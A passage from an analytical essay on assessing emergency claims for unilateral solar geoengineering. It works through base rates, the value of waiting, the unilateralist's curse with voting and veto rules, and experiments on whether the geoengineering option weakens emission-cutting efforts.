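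Anyone who accepts an emergency claim should therefore record at the start which facts make it an emergency, and assign someone outside the project to check whether those facts are still true. Secrecy makes this harder. Rotblat could act on the news about Germany only because it reached him, and most people working on the bomb did not know what they were building.

### How often the alarm is real

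Even good warning signs can mislead when real emergencies are rare. Suppose that 5% of emergency claims are true, and that a set of warning signs accompanies 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are true, and 40 of those show the signs. Of the 950 false claims, 190 also show them. So of the 230 claims that show the signs, only 40, or about 17%, are true.

The signs more than triple the chance that the emergency is real, which is a good reason to investigate and prepare, but the odds are still five to one that the claim is false. An official who remembers only that the signs appear in 80% of true emergencies will badly overestimate the chance that this one is real.

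Further evidence helps if it is independent. The claim starts at odds of 1 to 19, and each independent set of signs that is four times as common when such claims are true as when they are false multiplies those odds by four. A second set brings the chance that the claim is true to about 46%, and a third to about 77%. Three studies that rely on the same climate model should count as closer to one set than to three.

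The calculation also assumes that nobody is selecting the evidence. An actor that wants to deploy will look for alarming signs and publicise those it finds. If that raises the share of false claims that come with alarming signs from 20% to 60%, the chance that a claim with such signs is true falls to under 7%, barely above the chance before considering any signs.

The 5% is an assumption, because nobody knows the true figures. If 20% of claims were true, the original signs would imply a 50% chance of an emergency. People who agree about the new evidence may therefore disagree about whether there is an emergency only because they differ over how common real emergencies are.

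### What waiting is worth

Even an emergency that is probably real may not justify acting today. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and, independently, Claude Henry showed that a hard-to-reverse choice gives up the chance to use what one learns later, a loss that a simple comparison of expected gains and losses leaves out. The value of waiting is what an actor gains by keeping that chance, before subtracting the harm from delay.

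In an invented case, an intervention has a 70% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 200 units of harm. Acting now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = +10 on average, so it looks better than doing nothing. But suppose a year's delay would reveal which outcome to expect and reduce the benefit by 20 units. The actor would then go ahead only if the expected outcome were good.

| Choice | If it would do good (70%) | If it would do harm (30%) | Average |
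|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act now | +100 | −200 | +10 |
| Wait a year, then decide | +80 | 0 | +56 |
| Act now, with an early stop that caps the loss at 30 | +100 | −30 | +61 |

Waiting avoids an average loss of 60 and gives up an average benefit of 14, so it beats acting now by 46. If *p* is the chance that the intervention does good, *L* the loss if it does harm and *c* the benefit lost through delay, waiting is better whenever (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *pc*. In this case, delay would have to destroy about 86 of the 100 units of benefit for acting now to be better. An actor who claims that there is no time is in effect claiming that *c* is that large, and others can ask for evidence.

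The claim that there is no time is sometimes true. If a year's delay would carry us past a threshold after which the intervention is useless, acting now beats waiting by 10 to 0. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning does not support delay in general, because failing to act can also be irreversible.

A year of study will seldom give a certain answer, but it can still justify waiting. If the study is right 80% of the time, whatever the truth is, waiting is still worth about 33. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the study is right a little over 60% of the time. If the actor would learn nothing useful from the study, they should go ahead now or not at all. That is a real possibility for aerosols, because natural variability could hide their effect on local temperatures for a decade.

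Being able to stop early changes the answer because it makes the action easier to reverse. Acting now is then worth 61, which beats waiting. This is the best argument for a small, provisional start, since early injections would still be too small to cause a termination shock. But it works only if the operator is willing to stop. If carrying on would cause the full loss of 200, acting now beats waiting only if the operator is more than 90% likely to stop. A government that has staked its reputation on the programme, or hired thousands of people to run it, may be less likely than that to stop.

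In the case of the heatwave government, waiting would do much less harm than its announcement implies. The government needs years to build a fleet, and it can consult its neighbours and study the effects during that time. Consultation would delay the cooling only if it took longer than building the fleet.

### Comparing risk with risk

Much official writing on solar geoengineering now uses what supporters of the approach call a risk–risk framing, in which governments compare the risks of deploying geoengineering with the risks of climate change without it. Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering* (2023) traces the framing's spread from the US National Academy of Sciences in 2021 to the UN Environment Programme and the White House in 2023. It quotes the economist Gernot Wagner, who writes that "the decision is all about risk-risk tradeoffs".

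This framing accounts for the dangers of doing nothing, which people often overlook when they list the dangers of an intervention. A government that refuses to cool a warming planet is also accepting deaths.

The comparison can mislead if it includes only acting now and never acting. In the invented case above, acting now would look best because it scores +10 against 0 for never acting, although waiting is worth more than five times as much. The baseline also matters. Wagner asks readers to weigh geoengineering against "unmitigated climate change", and almost any remedy looks better beside the worst case than beside faster emission cuts and better protection from heat.

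McLaren objects that most modelling assumes a benevolent planner would run the programme for the whole world and solely to limit climate change, which he thinks makes the projected effects far too favourable. The objection is strongest against unilateral deployment, where one government picks the injection sites, serves its own population first and may face sanctions or sabotage. A fair comparison would weigh the programme that this government could actually run against doing nothing, waiting a year, starting smaller and running a joint programme.

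## Correct for the number of actors who could decide

This comparison gives a government an estimate of how much good its programme would do. Other governments that could run the same programme have their own estimates, and some will be too high. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the government with the highest estimate decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It leads to harmful actions too often, even when every actor means well and none is biased towards acting.

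"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives an example in which twenty countries could each cool the planet with aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead. The paper also gives the real case of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released them, but in 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting and reportedly said they could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

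### Why more actors mean more mistakes

Let *V* be the true value of an intervention to everyone, negative if it does more harm than good. Each of *N* actors sees *V* plus an error. The errors are independent, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no greater than *x*. If the intervention is harmful, an actor who trusts its own estimate stays out only if its error is too small to make the intervention look good, which happens with probability *F*(−*V*). All *N* actors stay out with probability *F*(−*V*)^*N*, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

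Suppose four states could act, their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is −1. Each state has an 84.1% chance of correctly staying out. The chance that all four do is 0.841⁴, or 50.1%, so a harmful project goes ahead about half the time. The chance rises quickly with the number of actors:

| Actors able to go ahead | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
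| Chance that at least one does | 16% | 29% | 50% | 82% | 97% |

Even if every actor is careful, at least one is likely to make a mistake if there are enough of them. If each of a hundred laboratories has a 1% chance of wrongly going ahead with a dangerous experiment, the chance that at least one does is 63%. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether this had already happened when scientists synthesised horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus.

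*N* includes every actor that could go ahead, even those that have considered the idea and declined. If only the United States and China could impose a full degree of cooling, *N* is 2. Many more governments could start a small programme, so a harmful small start is more likely than a harmful large one. Actors are also less likely to go ahead when the harm is greater, because they would have to be very wrong to miss it. With four states and *V* at −3, someone goes ahead only about 0.5% of the time. This is reassuring only if errors stay small compared with the harm, which nobody can assume for a technology that has never been used.

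The same thing happens in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field that would be worth the same to any of them. Each estimates how much oil the field holds, and the company with the most optimistic estimate wins and probably pays too much. With normally distributed errors, the highest of four estimates is on average about one standard deviation too high, and the highest of twenty is almost 1.9 too high. Adding bidders makes the average estimate more accurate but the highest one less accurate. A company that bids too much loses its own money, but a government that injects aerosols by mistake harms everyone.

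### How much to discount one's own estimate

Experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding less than their estimate. They consider what the field would be worth if their estimate were the highest, since that is when they would win. A government can reason the same way. Its decision to inject changes little if another state is going to inject anyway, so it should consider the case in which no other state will. In that case, the other states have probably seen less promising evidence, and the government's own estimate is likely to be too high.

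Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high an actor's estimate should be before it goes ahead. The best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. If all four states use a threshold of 1, a project with *V* at −1 goes ahead only if some state overestimates *V* by more than 2. Each state has a 2.3% chance of such an error, so the chance that at least one acts falls from about 50% to 9%.

The threshold also prevents some good projects. If *V* is +1 and the four states trust their own estimates, at least one acts 99.9% of the time. With the threshold, each acts half the time, so the chance that at least one acts falls to 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%.

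These thresholds depend on several assumptions. Before anyone looks at the evidence, a project is as likely to be good as bad, with *V* following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors are independent and have the same spread. All the actors know this, know how many of them there are, and use the same threshold. If good projects are rarer than bad ones, the threshold should be higher. One cautious state achieves little by itself, because the harmful project still goes ahead 42% of the time if the other three trust their own estimates.

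The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that people often forget that the curse depends on actors naively following their own judgement. Suppose each of four states receives a "good" or "bad" signal about the project, each signal is right 75% of the time, and good and bad projects are equally common. A state with a "good" signal assumes that the other three have stayed out because their signals were "bad". The chance that the project is good would then be only 10%, so it stays out too. But if every state reasons like this, they all stay out whatever their signals, and nothing can be inferred from their inaction. They can avoid this problem if each state with a "good" signal acts only some of the time, with a probability that falls as the number of actors rises.

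For fifteen actors that probability is about 15%. A bad project then goes ahead about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their own signal, and a good one does not go ahead about 18% of the time. That is an improvement, but a majority vote would get either kind of project wrong less than 2% of the time. Even letting one actor decide for all fifteen would be wrong only 25% of the time, compared with an average of 30% under this rule. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that when identical actors cannot communicate and all use their best shared strategy, none can improve the result by changing its own behaviour. He thought they could plausibly do better by taking different roles, if that were possible.

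### Three ways to conform

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, an actor that wants to serve the common good and could go ahead alone should make itself less likely to go ahead, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to follow it.

The most direct correction is for the actors to share data and reasoning until they agree, or at least understand why they disagree. This uses all the available evidence. But it takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as when scientists are deciding whether to publish a way to make a virus spread more easily.

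An actor can also discount its own estimate, as in the threshold rule. This requires no contact with other actors, but the actor must guess how many others could act and how reliable their estimates are. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this calculation well, since few real choices come with a single number for their value.

The remaining way is to defer to a group or an institution. The actor can still believe that the others are wrong, as long as it does not act on that belief. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule works, such as letting the tallest person decide, because it stops the most optimistic actor from choosing for everyone. More sensible rules are to follow existing law, hold a majority vote, or, if a vote is impossible, imagine how one would go.

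The table compares the rules using the same four states and assumptions. The last column gives each rule's average outcome value over all the projects that might come up, and perfect knowledge would score 0.40.

| Rule | Harmful project (*V* = −1) goes ahead | Good project (*V* = +1) goes ahead | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any state may act on its own estimate | 49.9% | 99.9% | 0.23 |
| One state, chosen in advance, decides | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.28 |
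| Any state may act if its estimate exceeds 1 | 8.8% | 93.8% | 0.33 |
| At least three of the four must approve | 1.4% | 87.9% | 0.33 |
| The states average their estimates | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0.36 |
| All four must approve | 0.1% | 50.1% | 0.23 |

Four well-meaning states that each trust their own judgement do worse on average than one state deciding for all of them. They do best when they share their estimates, but a simple vote achieves most of that benefit.

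A vote requires deciding who should take part. The states able to inject aerosols are easy to identify, but some countries may lack the equipment because they decided long ago that the idea was bad, and leaving them out would tilt the vote towards action. Bostrom and colleagues also consider including everyone the project would affect, which for aerosols means every country. A neighbour that fears for its monsoon has more at stake than a distant power with a suitable fleet. The paper also sees a case for excluding a country that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result.

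### What survives when time is short

Discounting and imagining a vote take almost no time, although an actor that claims an emergency will usually say it has no time for them. An official can ask within minutes how many others could have done the same thing and why they have not.

Haste also makes the curse worse. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) links the quality of a decision to the time and effort spent on it. If rushing doubles the spread of the four states' errors, the chance that one of them proceeds with the harmful project rises from 50% to 77%. So an actor in a hurry should usually discount its estimate more heavily than one with time to study.

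A real emergency makes acting more valuable, but other capable actors can often see it too. If they agree that it calls for this response, the actor has little reason to fear that it alone has misjudged. No state protested when Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, and other states would probably have approved the bombing if they had been asked to vote. If the others have seen the same evidence and held back, the actor needs to explain why. They may be in less danger, lack information that the actor has, or be right to hold back.

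Rotblat faced this choice before he joined the Manhattan Project. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. At first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which according to Bostrom et al. set off Britain's own project. Because the threat seemed urgent, he broke a silence that other scientists may also have been keeping.

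An emergency may leave no time for full deliberation, but there is usually time for a brief exchange. Four governments can telephone each other with a yes or no in an afternoon, and a rule that three must approve would cut the chance of the harmful project to 1.4%. Deferring to an institution is also quick if one already exists. No international body has the authority to decide on solar geoengineering, and following national law would not help much, because the country with the most permissive law would then decide for everyone. It would be better for governments to agree beforehand on a small group that could decide quickly.

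The heatwave government has less excuse than most for acting alone, because while it builds its fleet it has time for a full exchange of evidence and a vote that includes its neighbours. If it refuses both, it probably fears losing the vote.

### When any one actor can block

The same mathematics applies in reverse when every actor has a veto. The most pessimistic actor then decides, and good projects fail too often. In the Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the god Baldr could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can also block its resolutions, though they often do so out of national interest as well as honest disagreement.

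In the table above, requiring all four states to approve almost always blocks harmful projects but also blocks half of the good ones. With twenty states, a project with *V* at +1 would win unanimous approval only 3% of the time. A treaty that let any country forbid aerosol injection would therefore be close to a permanent ban, whatever the evidence showed.

Economists have studied the same trade-off inside companies. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares a lenient rule, under which a project passes if either of two reviewers accepts it, with a strict rule, under which both must accept it. If each reviewer accepts a project with probability *p*, the chance that it passes is *p*(2 − *p*) under the lenient rule and *p*² under the strict one. Suppose each reviewer accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. The lenient rule then passes 96% of good projects and 51%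 of bad ones, while the strict rule passes 64% and 9%. Which rule is better depends on how common bad projects are and how much damage they do. For a committee, the best number of approvals to require may lie between one and all, and *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) analyses how that number changes with the circumstances.

Vetoes may not make people more cautious. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, modelled a jury that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, which suggests that they saw evidence of guilt, so a juror with doubts may still vote to convict. In the model, requiring unanimity can produce many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

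People behaved only partly like this in a laboratory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six made jury-like decisions. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own evidence, but the groups still made fewer wrongful convictions than under majority rule. So vetoes probably do prevent some harmful actions, which is mainly what a government worried about aerosols wants from them.

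A supermajority is a reasonable compromise. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) argues for a different compromise, majority rule with veto power. For actions that are hard to reverse, the value of waiting favours a stricter rule, unless the emergency is real and acting next year would be too late.

### Where the argument weakens

The calculations assume independent errors, but governments often rely on the same climate models and papers. If half of the variation in the four states' errors comes from a shared source, the chance that someone goes ahead with the harmful project falls from 50% to about 37%. If they all make exactly the same error, it falls to 16%, the figure for one state. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make voting a weaker remedy, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that all the voters share. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's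 "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post discussed below, gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from one guru. Their agreement provides about as much evidence as the guru's opinion alone.

Discounting estimates does not resolve disagreements over values. The free driver goes further than others because it wants more cooling. It may have made no mistake about the effects, and more accurate forecasts would not change its mind. It still has no right to impose its preference on everyone else, because that would be unfair. To find out whether they disagree about effects or values, governments could each publish forecasts of rainfall, temperature and deaths with and without the injections. If the forecasts match and the governments still disagree, the dispute is about values or interests, and they will have to bargain or vote.

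Self-interest makes harmful action even more likely. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that a selfish actor's interests may conflict with everyone else's, and that it may also overestimate the benefit to itself. A principle addressed to people of goodwill will not restrain such an actor. It may also sincerely believe that it is serving the common good, especially if its own people are dying. Others therefore need a way to enforce limits.

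Fear of rivals can push actors the same way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses "unilateralist's curse" for a race in which the actors most afraid of a catastrophe hurry to act before a less careful rival does. Discounting an optimistic estimate would not stop that race, because fear of the rival drives it.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often prevent the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria but might also have side effects should usually pass it on for further testing. Later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs, so being too optimistic at that point does little harm. He also thinks it very unlikely that a single city would start a major geoengineering project over the objections of the rest of the world, since governments are used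 to settling such matters by negotiation.

Armstrong makes exceptions for small chances of extreme harm, for poorly regulated areas and for new technologies. Large-scale aerosol injection arguably falls under all three. His reasoning also gives a useful test for other cases. An actor can follow its own judgement if someone else will check the decision before it does serious harm. Once a government is injecting millions of tonnes a year, a regulator can no longer quietly drop the project.

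### What history says about conformity

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. People now admire many mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted to stop them. In their 2013 draft they admit, with some embarrassment, that the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. In the published version they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have lost a vote among the people able to do it. He might have won a vote that included the public, which is another reason to consult more people than those able to act.

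The post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession with other examples, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that punishment, loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. It recommends that those who want to stop an action argue about its specific harms. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) raises a related doubt, which is that people may already conform, without thinking about it, about as much as the principle requires.

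Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than unsuccessful ones. They also suggest that past scholars may have deferred so much to authority that the curse pushed them closer to the right balance. The 2013 draft adds that humanity may have been lucky. If the results of many inventions were linked, the long run of good outcomes may amount to one large bet that humanity happened to win.

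These explanations lead to different advice. If past success was luck, people should adopt the principle now. If strong pressure to conform was holding people back, and still is, adopting it could make matters worse. That risk seems less serious for a government considering aerosols, because much of the pressure on its leaders comes from their own voters, who may reward them for defying other countries in a heatwave.

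The post is right that the principle should not apply to everything. A scientist who publishes an unpopular theory leaves others free to test and reject it, and Tubman did not impose a risk on millions of people who had no say. The case for conformity is much stronger for actions that affect many people and are hard to reverse. In the comments, one reader argued that technology now makes such actions more common, and another replied that people in every age could say the same. That dispute is hard to settle, but it hardly matters for aerosols, because the other countries could not opt out of the cooling.

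## Check whether the emergency option weakens other efforts

A cooling programme could do harm before it releases any aerosols. If people expect aerosols to hold temperatures down, they may put less effort into cutting emissions, and the world would then need more cooling for longer. This worry is usually called moral hazard. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) reports that Jesse Reynolds considers it the most widespread reason for resisting solar geoengineering.

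### A term borrowed from insurance

*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) explains moral hazard with the example of fire insurance. An owner who has insured a house has less reason to prevent a fire, because the insurer will bear most of the loss. *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) uses a narrower definition, under which someone who takes up skydiving after getting good health insurance has fallen into moral hazard only if the new risks exceed the added coverage.

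The condition matters for aerosols because some reduction in efforts to cut emissions could be reasonable. Suppose the option of injecting aerosols would prevent 20 units of climate damage on average. If people respond by emitting enough to cause 10 more units, the world is still 10 units better off. If they emit enough to cause 30 more, the world is 10 units worse off than it would have been without the option. The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses, since the cooling might mainly help one hot country while the extra carbon dioxide acidifies oceans worldwide.

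Several scholars think "moral hazard" is the wrong name. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, a policy brief on Gernot Wagner's website, calls it a misnomer and prefers "crowding out", where one response to climate change displaces another. Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, also mention "lack of self-control" and "risk compensation". Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels safer. Critics could make the same charge against AI safety measures that are used to justify faster development. McLaren's term, "mitigation deterrence", covers any way the geoengineering option leads to smaller emission cuts, whether or not anyone feels safer.

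The legal scholar Albert Lin compared geoengineering research to an insurance policy, with the government as insurer and the public as the insured. The comparison fits badly when the whole world both emits and suffers the effects, because there is no outside insurer to pay. It fits unilateral deployment rather well, since a government that keeps burning coal because it plans to inject aerosols leaves part of the risk with neighbours who never agreed to insure it.

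Effort could weaken in different ways. Individuals might relax and stop supporting carbon taxes or changing their own habits. Governments might set weaker targets, perhaps because they expect another country to do the cooling. Fossil fuel companies might cite the option as a reason to delay regulation, which could work even if voters and ministers were as worried about the climate as before. Most experiments have tested only whether individuals relax.

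### Whether individuals relax

Early results conflicted. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that reading about geoengineering reduced Americans' support for emission cuts when the description was highly optimistic and suggested that people would not have to do much more. But Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) found that telling Americans about solar geoengineering increased their support for a national carbon tax. In an earlier German experiment with about 650 people, Christine Merk and colleagues found that information about aerosol geoengineering made participants more willing to pay for emission cuts, possibly because the technology frightened them.

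Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo suspected that inconsistent methods explained some of the conflict. People who know that a study is about climate change may answer differently, and any text about the climate may make people more willing to act by reminding them of it. So the researchers advertised a study of current topics and gave everyone three short texts. Two were about abortion and gene editing, and the third was about solar geoengineering, ordinary emission cuts or racism, depending on the group. Participants earned a little money by answering questions about the texts, and could then give some of it to climate charities or click on links to climate petitions. They also reported their support for a carbon tax and their intentions to reduce their own emissions.

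In the final sample of 2,284 Americans, reading about geoengineering made no significant difference to what people did or said. The researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect of a given size, and concluded that there was no meaningfully large effect.

An effect too small to count as meaningful in an experiment could still matter in politics. The researchers planned a sample large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect that explained about 1% of the variation in responses, which is a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation between two equal groups. The study could easily have missed a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation. If support for a carbon tax followed a normal distribution and the whole electorate moved against the tax by that much, the share in favour would fall from 52% to 48%.

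Merk and Wagner had a much larger sample but a much weaker measure of effort. They ran Facebook adverts for a large US environmental group, which stayed anonymous, and about 340,000 users saw one each. Some adverts were about cutting emissions and others about geoengineering. The researchers counted how many people "liked" the group's page or signed up for its newsletter.

In the first experiment, with 171,607 users in June 2018, adverts that presented solar geoengineering as part of a "rational" or "sensible" climate policy did about as well as adverts for clean technology. Only an advert hostile to geoengineering made a difference, and only among people interested in the environment. Compared with attacking Big Oil directly, calling geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse" raised likes among conservatives by 0.61 percentage points and lowered them among liberals by 0.74.

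The newsletter experiment, with about 91,000 users in 2019, is harder to dismiss. Among liberals, 2.06% signed up after an advert about cutting emissions, compared with 1.25% after one that presented solar geoengineering as a substitute for emission cuts and 0.89% after one that told them not to be distracted by geoengineering. Sign-ups fell among moderates too, but the differences among conservatives were not significant. Merk and Wagner say that geoengineering crowded out engagement with climate action in this experiment.

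That reading is doubtful, because the substitute advert asked people to support work exploring solar geoengineering, so a poor response may only mean that few of them wanted that work. The advert urging people to concentrate on emissions did worst among liberals. If readers had relaxed because they believed in a backup, the advert promising one should have done worse. When about 82,000 other users saw the same messages with a request for a like, the warning against distraction raised the response among moderates from 2.55% to 3.56%. People may simply have found some adverts more appealing than others.

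Together, these studies make it unlikely that a short, balanced account of geoengineering causes a large drop in individual effort. They can't show what years of campaigning would do, or how people would behave once aircraft were flying and temperatures had stopped rising. Clicking "like" takes almost no effort, and all the participants knew that the technology was still only an idea.

### Games in which someone can use the technology

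Laboratory games are closer to the real problem because players can use the option themselves and be harmed by others' use of it. Cherry and colleagues put 120 students into groups of three. In each of 15 rounds, every player could invest some of their 100 units of play money in "mitigation", which reduced a coming loss for the whole group. From the sixth round, about half the players could also deploy a free technology after seeing how much their group had invested. It reduced the remaining loss but never eliminated it. Players differed in how much of the technology they wanted, and the highest level anyone chose applied to all three group members.

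Before the option appeared, the two groups of players invested almost the same amount in mitigation, averaging 47.7 and 48.1 units. Investment then fell in both groups, as it usually does in such games, but in the last ten rounds players with the option averaged 41.0 units, about a quarter more than the 32.6 units invested by players without it. Players with the option also behaved as free drivers, choosing about 25% more of the cooling technology than was best for the group. The researchers think fear of this may explain the extra investment, because a player who worries that someone else will choose too much cooling can reduce the need for it by investing more in mitigation. The rules also changed after round five for only one group, and that fresh start may by itself have revived some cooperation.

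A later game, in Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy's *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (2023), made the technology risky. The 104 participants played in groups of four, and each group had 200 tokens in total. If a group contributed 100 tokens, it avoided the loss. If it fell short and the technology was available, any one player could deploy it for free. Deploying it would either save everyone's remaining tokens or wipe them all out. Players knew the odds before deciding how much to contribute.

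| Chance that the technology works | Average group contribution | Groups that reached 100 tokens | Players who chose to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technology available | 77.9 | 8% | – |
| 10% | 95.0 | 39% | 7% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33% | 3% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36% | 15% |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8% | 80% |

In theory, players who cared only about their average winnings should never have contributed more because the technology existed, and they should have contributed nothing when it was 90% likely to work. Real players contributed more whenever the technology was dangerous, and their fear was justified. With a 50% chance of success, 15% of players chose to deploy. Because of the unilateralist's curse, the risk is higher for a group. If four players decide independently at that rate, at least one will deploy about half the time. Even with a 10% chance of success, the same calculation gives a deployment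 in about one group in four.

When the technology was 90% likely to work, contributions were 16% lower than without it. The difference in group contributions was not statistically significant, with only 36 group results at that level, so it may have been chance. But it fits what Raimi and colleagues found about optimistic descriptions. People seem more likely to relax when they trust the remedy. A government defending its own cooling programme will want to describe it as safe and effective, which is probably the message most likely to weaken other efforts.

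The players' fear shouldn't reassure a government much, either, because extra effort in the game brought results within minutes. A country that cuts its emissions this year to discourage a neighbour from injecting may wait decades for a noticeable effect on temperature, and the neighbour may inject anyway.

### Policymakers who expect others to relax

People may also do harm by wrongly expecting a moral hazard. Andrews and colleagues tested this in an online game with real money. Four players were citizens with 100 tokens each, and a disaster would take everything unless they contributed 160 tokens between them. A fifth player, the policymaker, couldn't contribute but could use geoengineering at no cost. It would either prevent the disaster completely or have no effect.

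The policymaker knew the technology's chance of success, which was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%. The citizens knew the possible values, but learned only whether the policymaker had used the technology. Contributing still made sense for them. If each paid a fair share of 40 tokens, each kept 60 for certain. If nobody paid, each would keep 100 tokens if the technology worked, but its chance of success averaged 50%, so each could expect 50 tokens on average.

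*Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022) reports a game in which citizens contributed the same amount to climate mitigation whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering. Policymakers didn't use it because they expected citizens to contribute less if they did. The paper's term for this is moral hazard anticipation. Everyone would have been better off if the policymakers had used the technology. Holding back makes most sense when the technology will probably fail, because the group then depends on contributions.

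The game gave policymakers no good reason to hold back, since the technology was free and could not make things worse. A real government has many reasons not to inject aerosols, even if nobody would relax about cutting emissions. But the result should worry officials who want to keep planning secret so that the public does not relax. Secrecy would prevent consultation, and there is little evidence that it would protect support for emission cuts.

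### Whether public opinion is the right place to look

The players in these experiments did not include oil companies, lobbyists or finance ministers. Olaf Corry (2025) centred an objection on this gap in a post to a geoengineering mailing list in October. He was criticising an experiment, published that September, in which 2,509 US residents read about solar geoengineering, emission cuts, both or neither, and then rated eight climate policies. Information about geoengineering did not affect average support for the policies, but it made people slightly less confident that technology could solve the problem without emission cuts. The researchers concluded that concern about moral hazard should not discourage research, as long as the public hears realistic messages.

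Corry called this "a huge leap". He argued that public opinion does not decide how one climate policy affects another, and that elites would probably control solar geoengineering more tightly than they control emission cuts. Markets, ideology or party politics could make solar geoengineering a justification for slower cuts, whatever voters thought. Polls already show that a substantial majority of Americans favour faster emission cuts and joining international treaties, so public support is evidently not enough to bring these about.

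Merk and Wagner write that their findings are not a good guide to whether crowding out will occur in real policy, which may depend more on vested interests and on what policymakers believe the public thinks. The brief on Wagner's website says that vested interests "will surely exploit" the emergency option in order to do too little about emissions.

Elites can change public opinion as well as ignore it. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024), a preprint, describes an experiment in which 2,000 American voters' support for geoengineering depended strongly on whether the information came from their own party. The party source outweighed any effect of presenting the technology as an addition to emission cuts, as a replacement for them or as a moral hazard. If a party leader started to promote aerosols as a replacement, supporters might follow, and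 a study that gives people a neutral text would not detect that shift.

MacCracken (2025), who has worked on climate change for fifty years, replied to Corry that cheap solar and wind power have weakened the old worry that an emergency option would weaken other efforts. He doesn't expect the world to return to coal and oil, because they can't compete on price. He thinks delay is now the greater hazard, and compares the debate to arguing over whether a tourniquet is fully approved while an accident victim bleeds.

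The point about prices reasonably answers part of the objection. But emissions can keep falling and still fall more slowly than they otherwise would, and MacCracken himself says that natural gas remains competitive in some places. The tourniquet comparison is also an emergency claim and should be tested like any other. Unlike a tourniquet, which is applied only to the person who is bleeding, a climate intervention would also change the weather for other people.

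Research should be treated differently from deployment. The brief on Wagner's website accepts that crowding out is real but says it should not be an excuse to refuse research. *Green Moral Hazards*, by Wagner and Daniel Zizzamia, argues from American history that dismissing geoengineering on these grounds is often unproductive, and advises opponents to use the subject to draw attention to the underlying problem instead. This is persuasive for computer models and small trials. Experiments have repeatedly failed to confirm the fear of crowding out, so it is a poor reason to stop people from learning whether a technology works.

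That reply does not extend to deployment. The experiments have not confirmed that individuals relax their other efforts, but they have hardly tested whether governments and companies do. Corry wanted to replace the choice between allowing all research and banning it all with a discussion of which kinds to allow and on what conditions.

### What to check, and what to tie to the cooling

Even without time to wait for a better experiment, an official judging an emergency claim can ask who might reduce their efforts, where the reduction would show up, and what could prevent it.

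| Whose effort might fall | Where it would show | What could help prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and households | Surveys on carbon taxes and similar laws, before and after the announcement | Plain public statements of what the cooling cannot do |
| The government that injects | Its emission targets, and its spending on cooling centres and the power grid | A rule that it may increase the cooling only after meeting its targets |
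| Other governments | Weaker pledges and missed deadlines, above all among large emitters | An agreement that joins limits on cooling to emission cuts |
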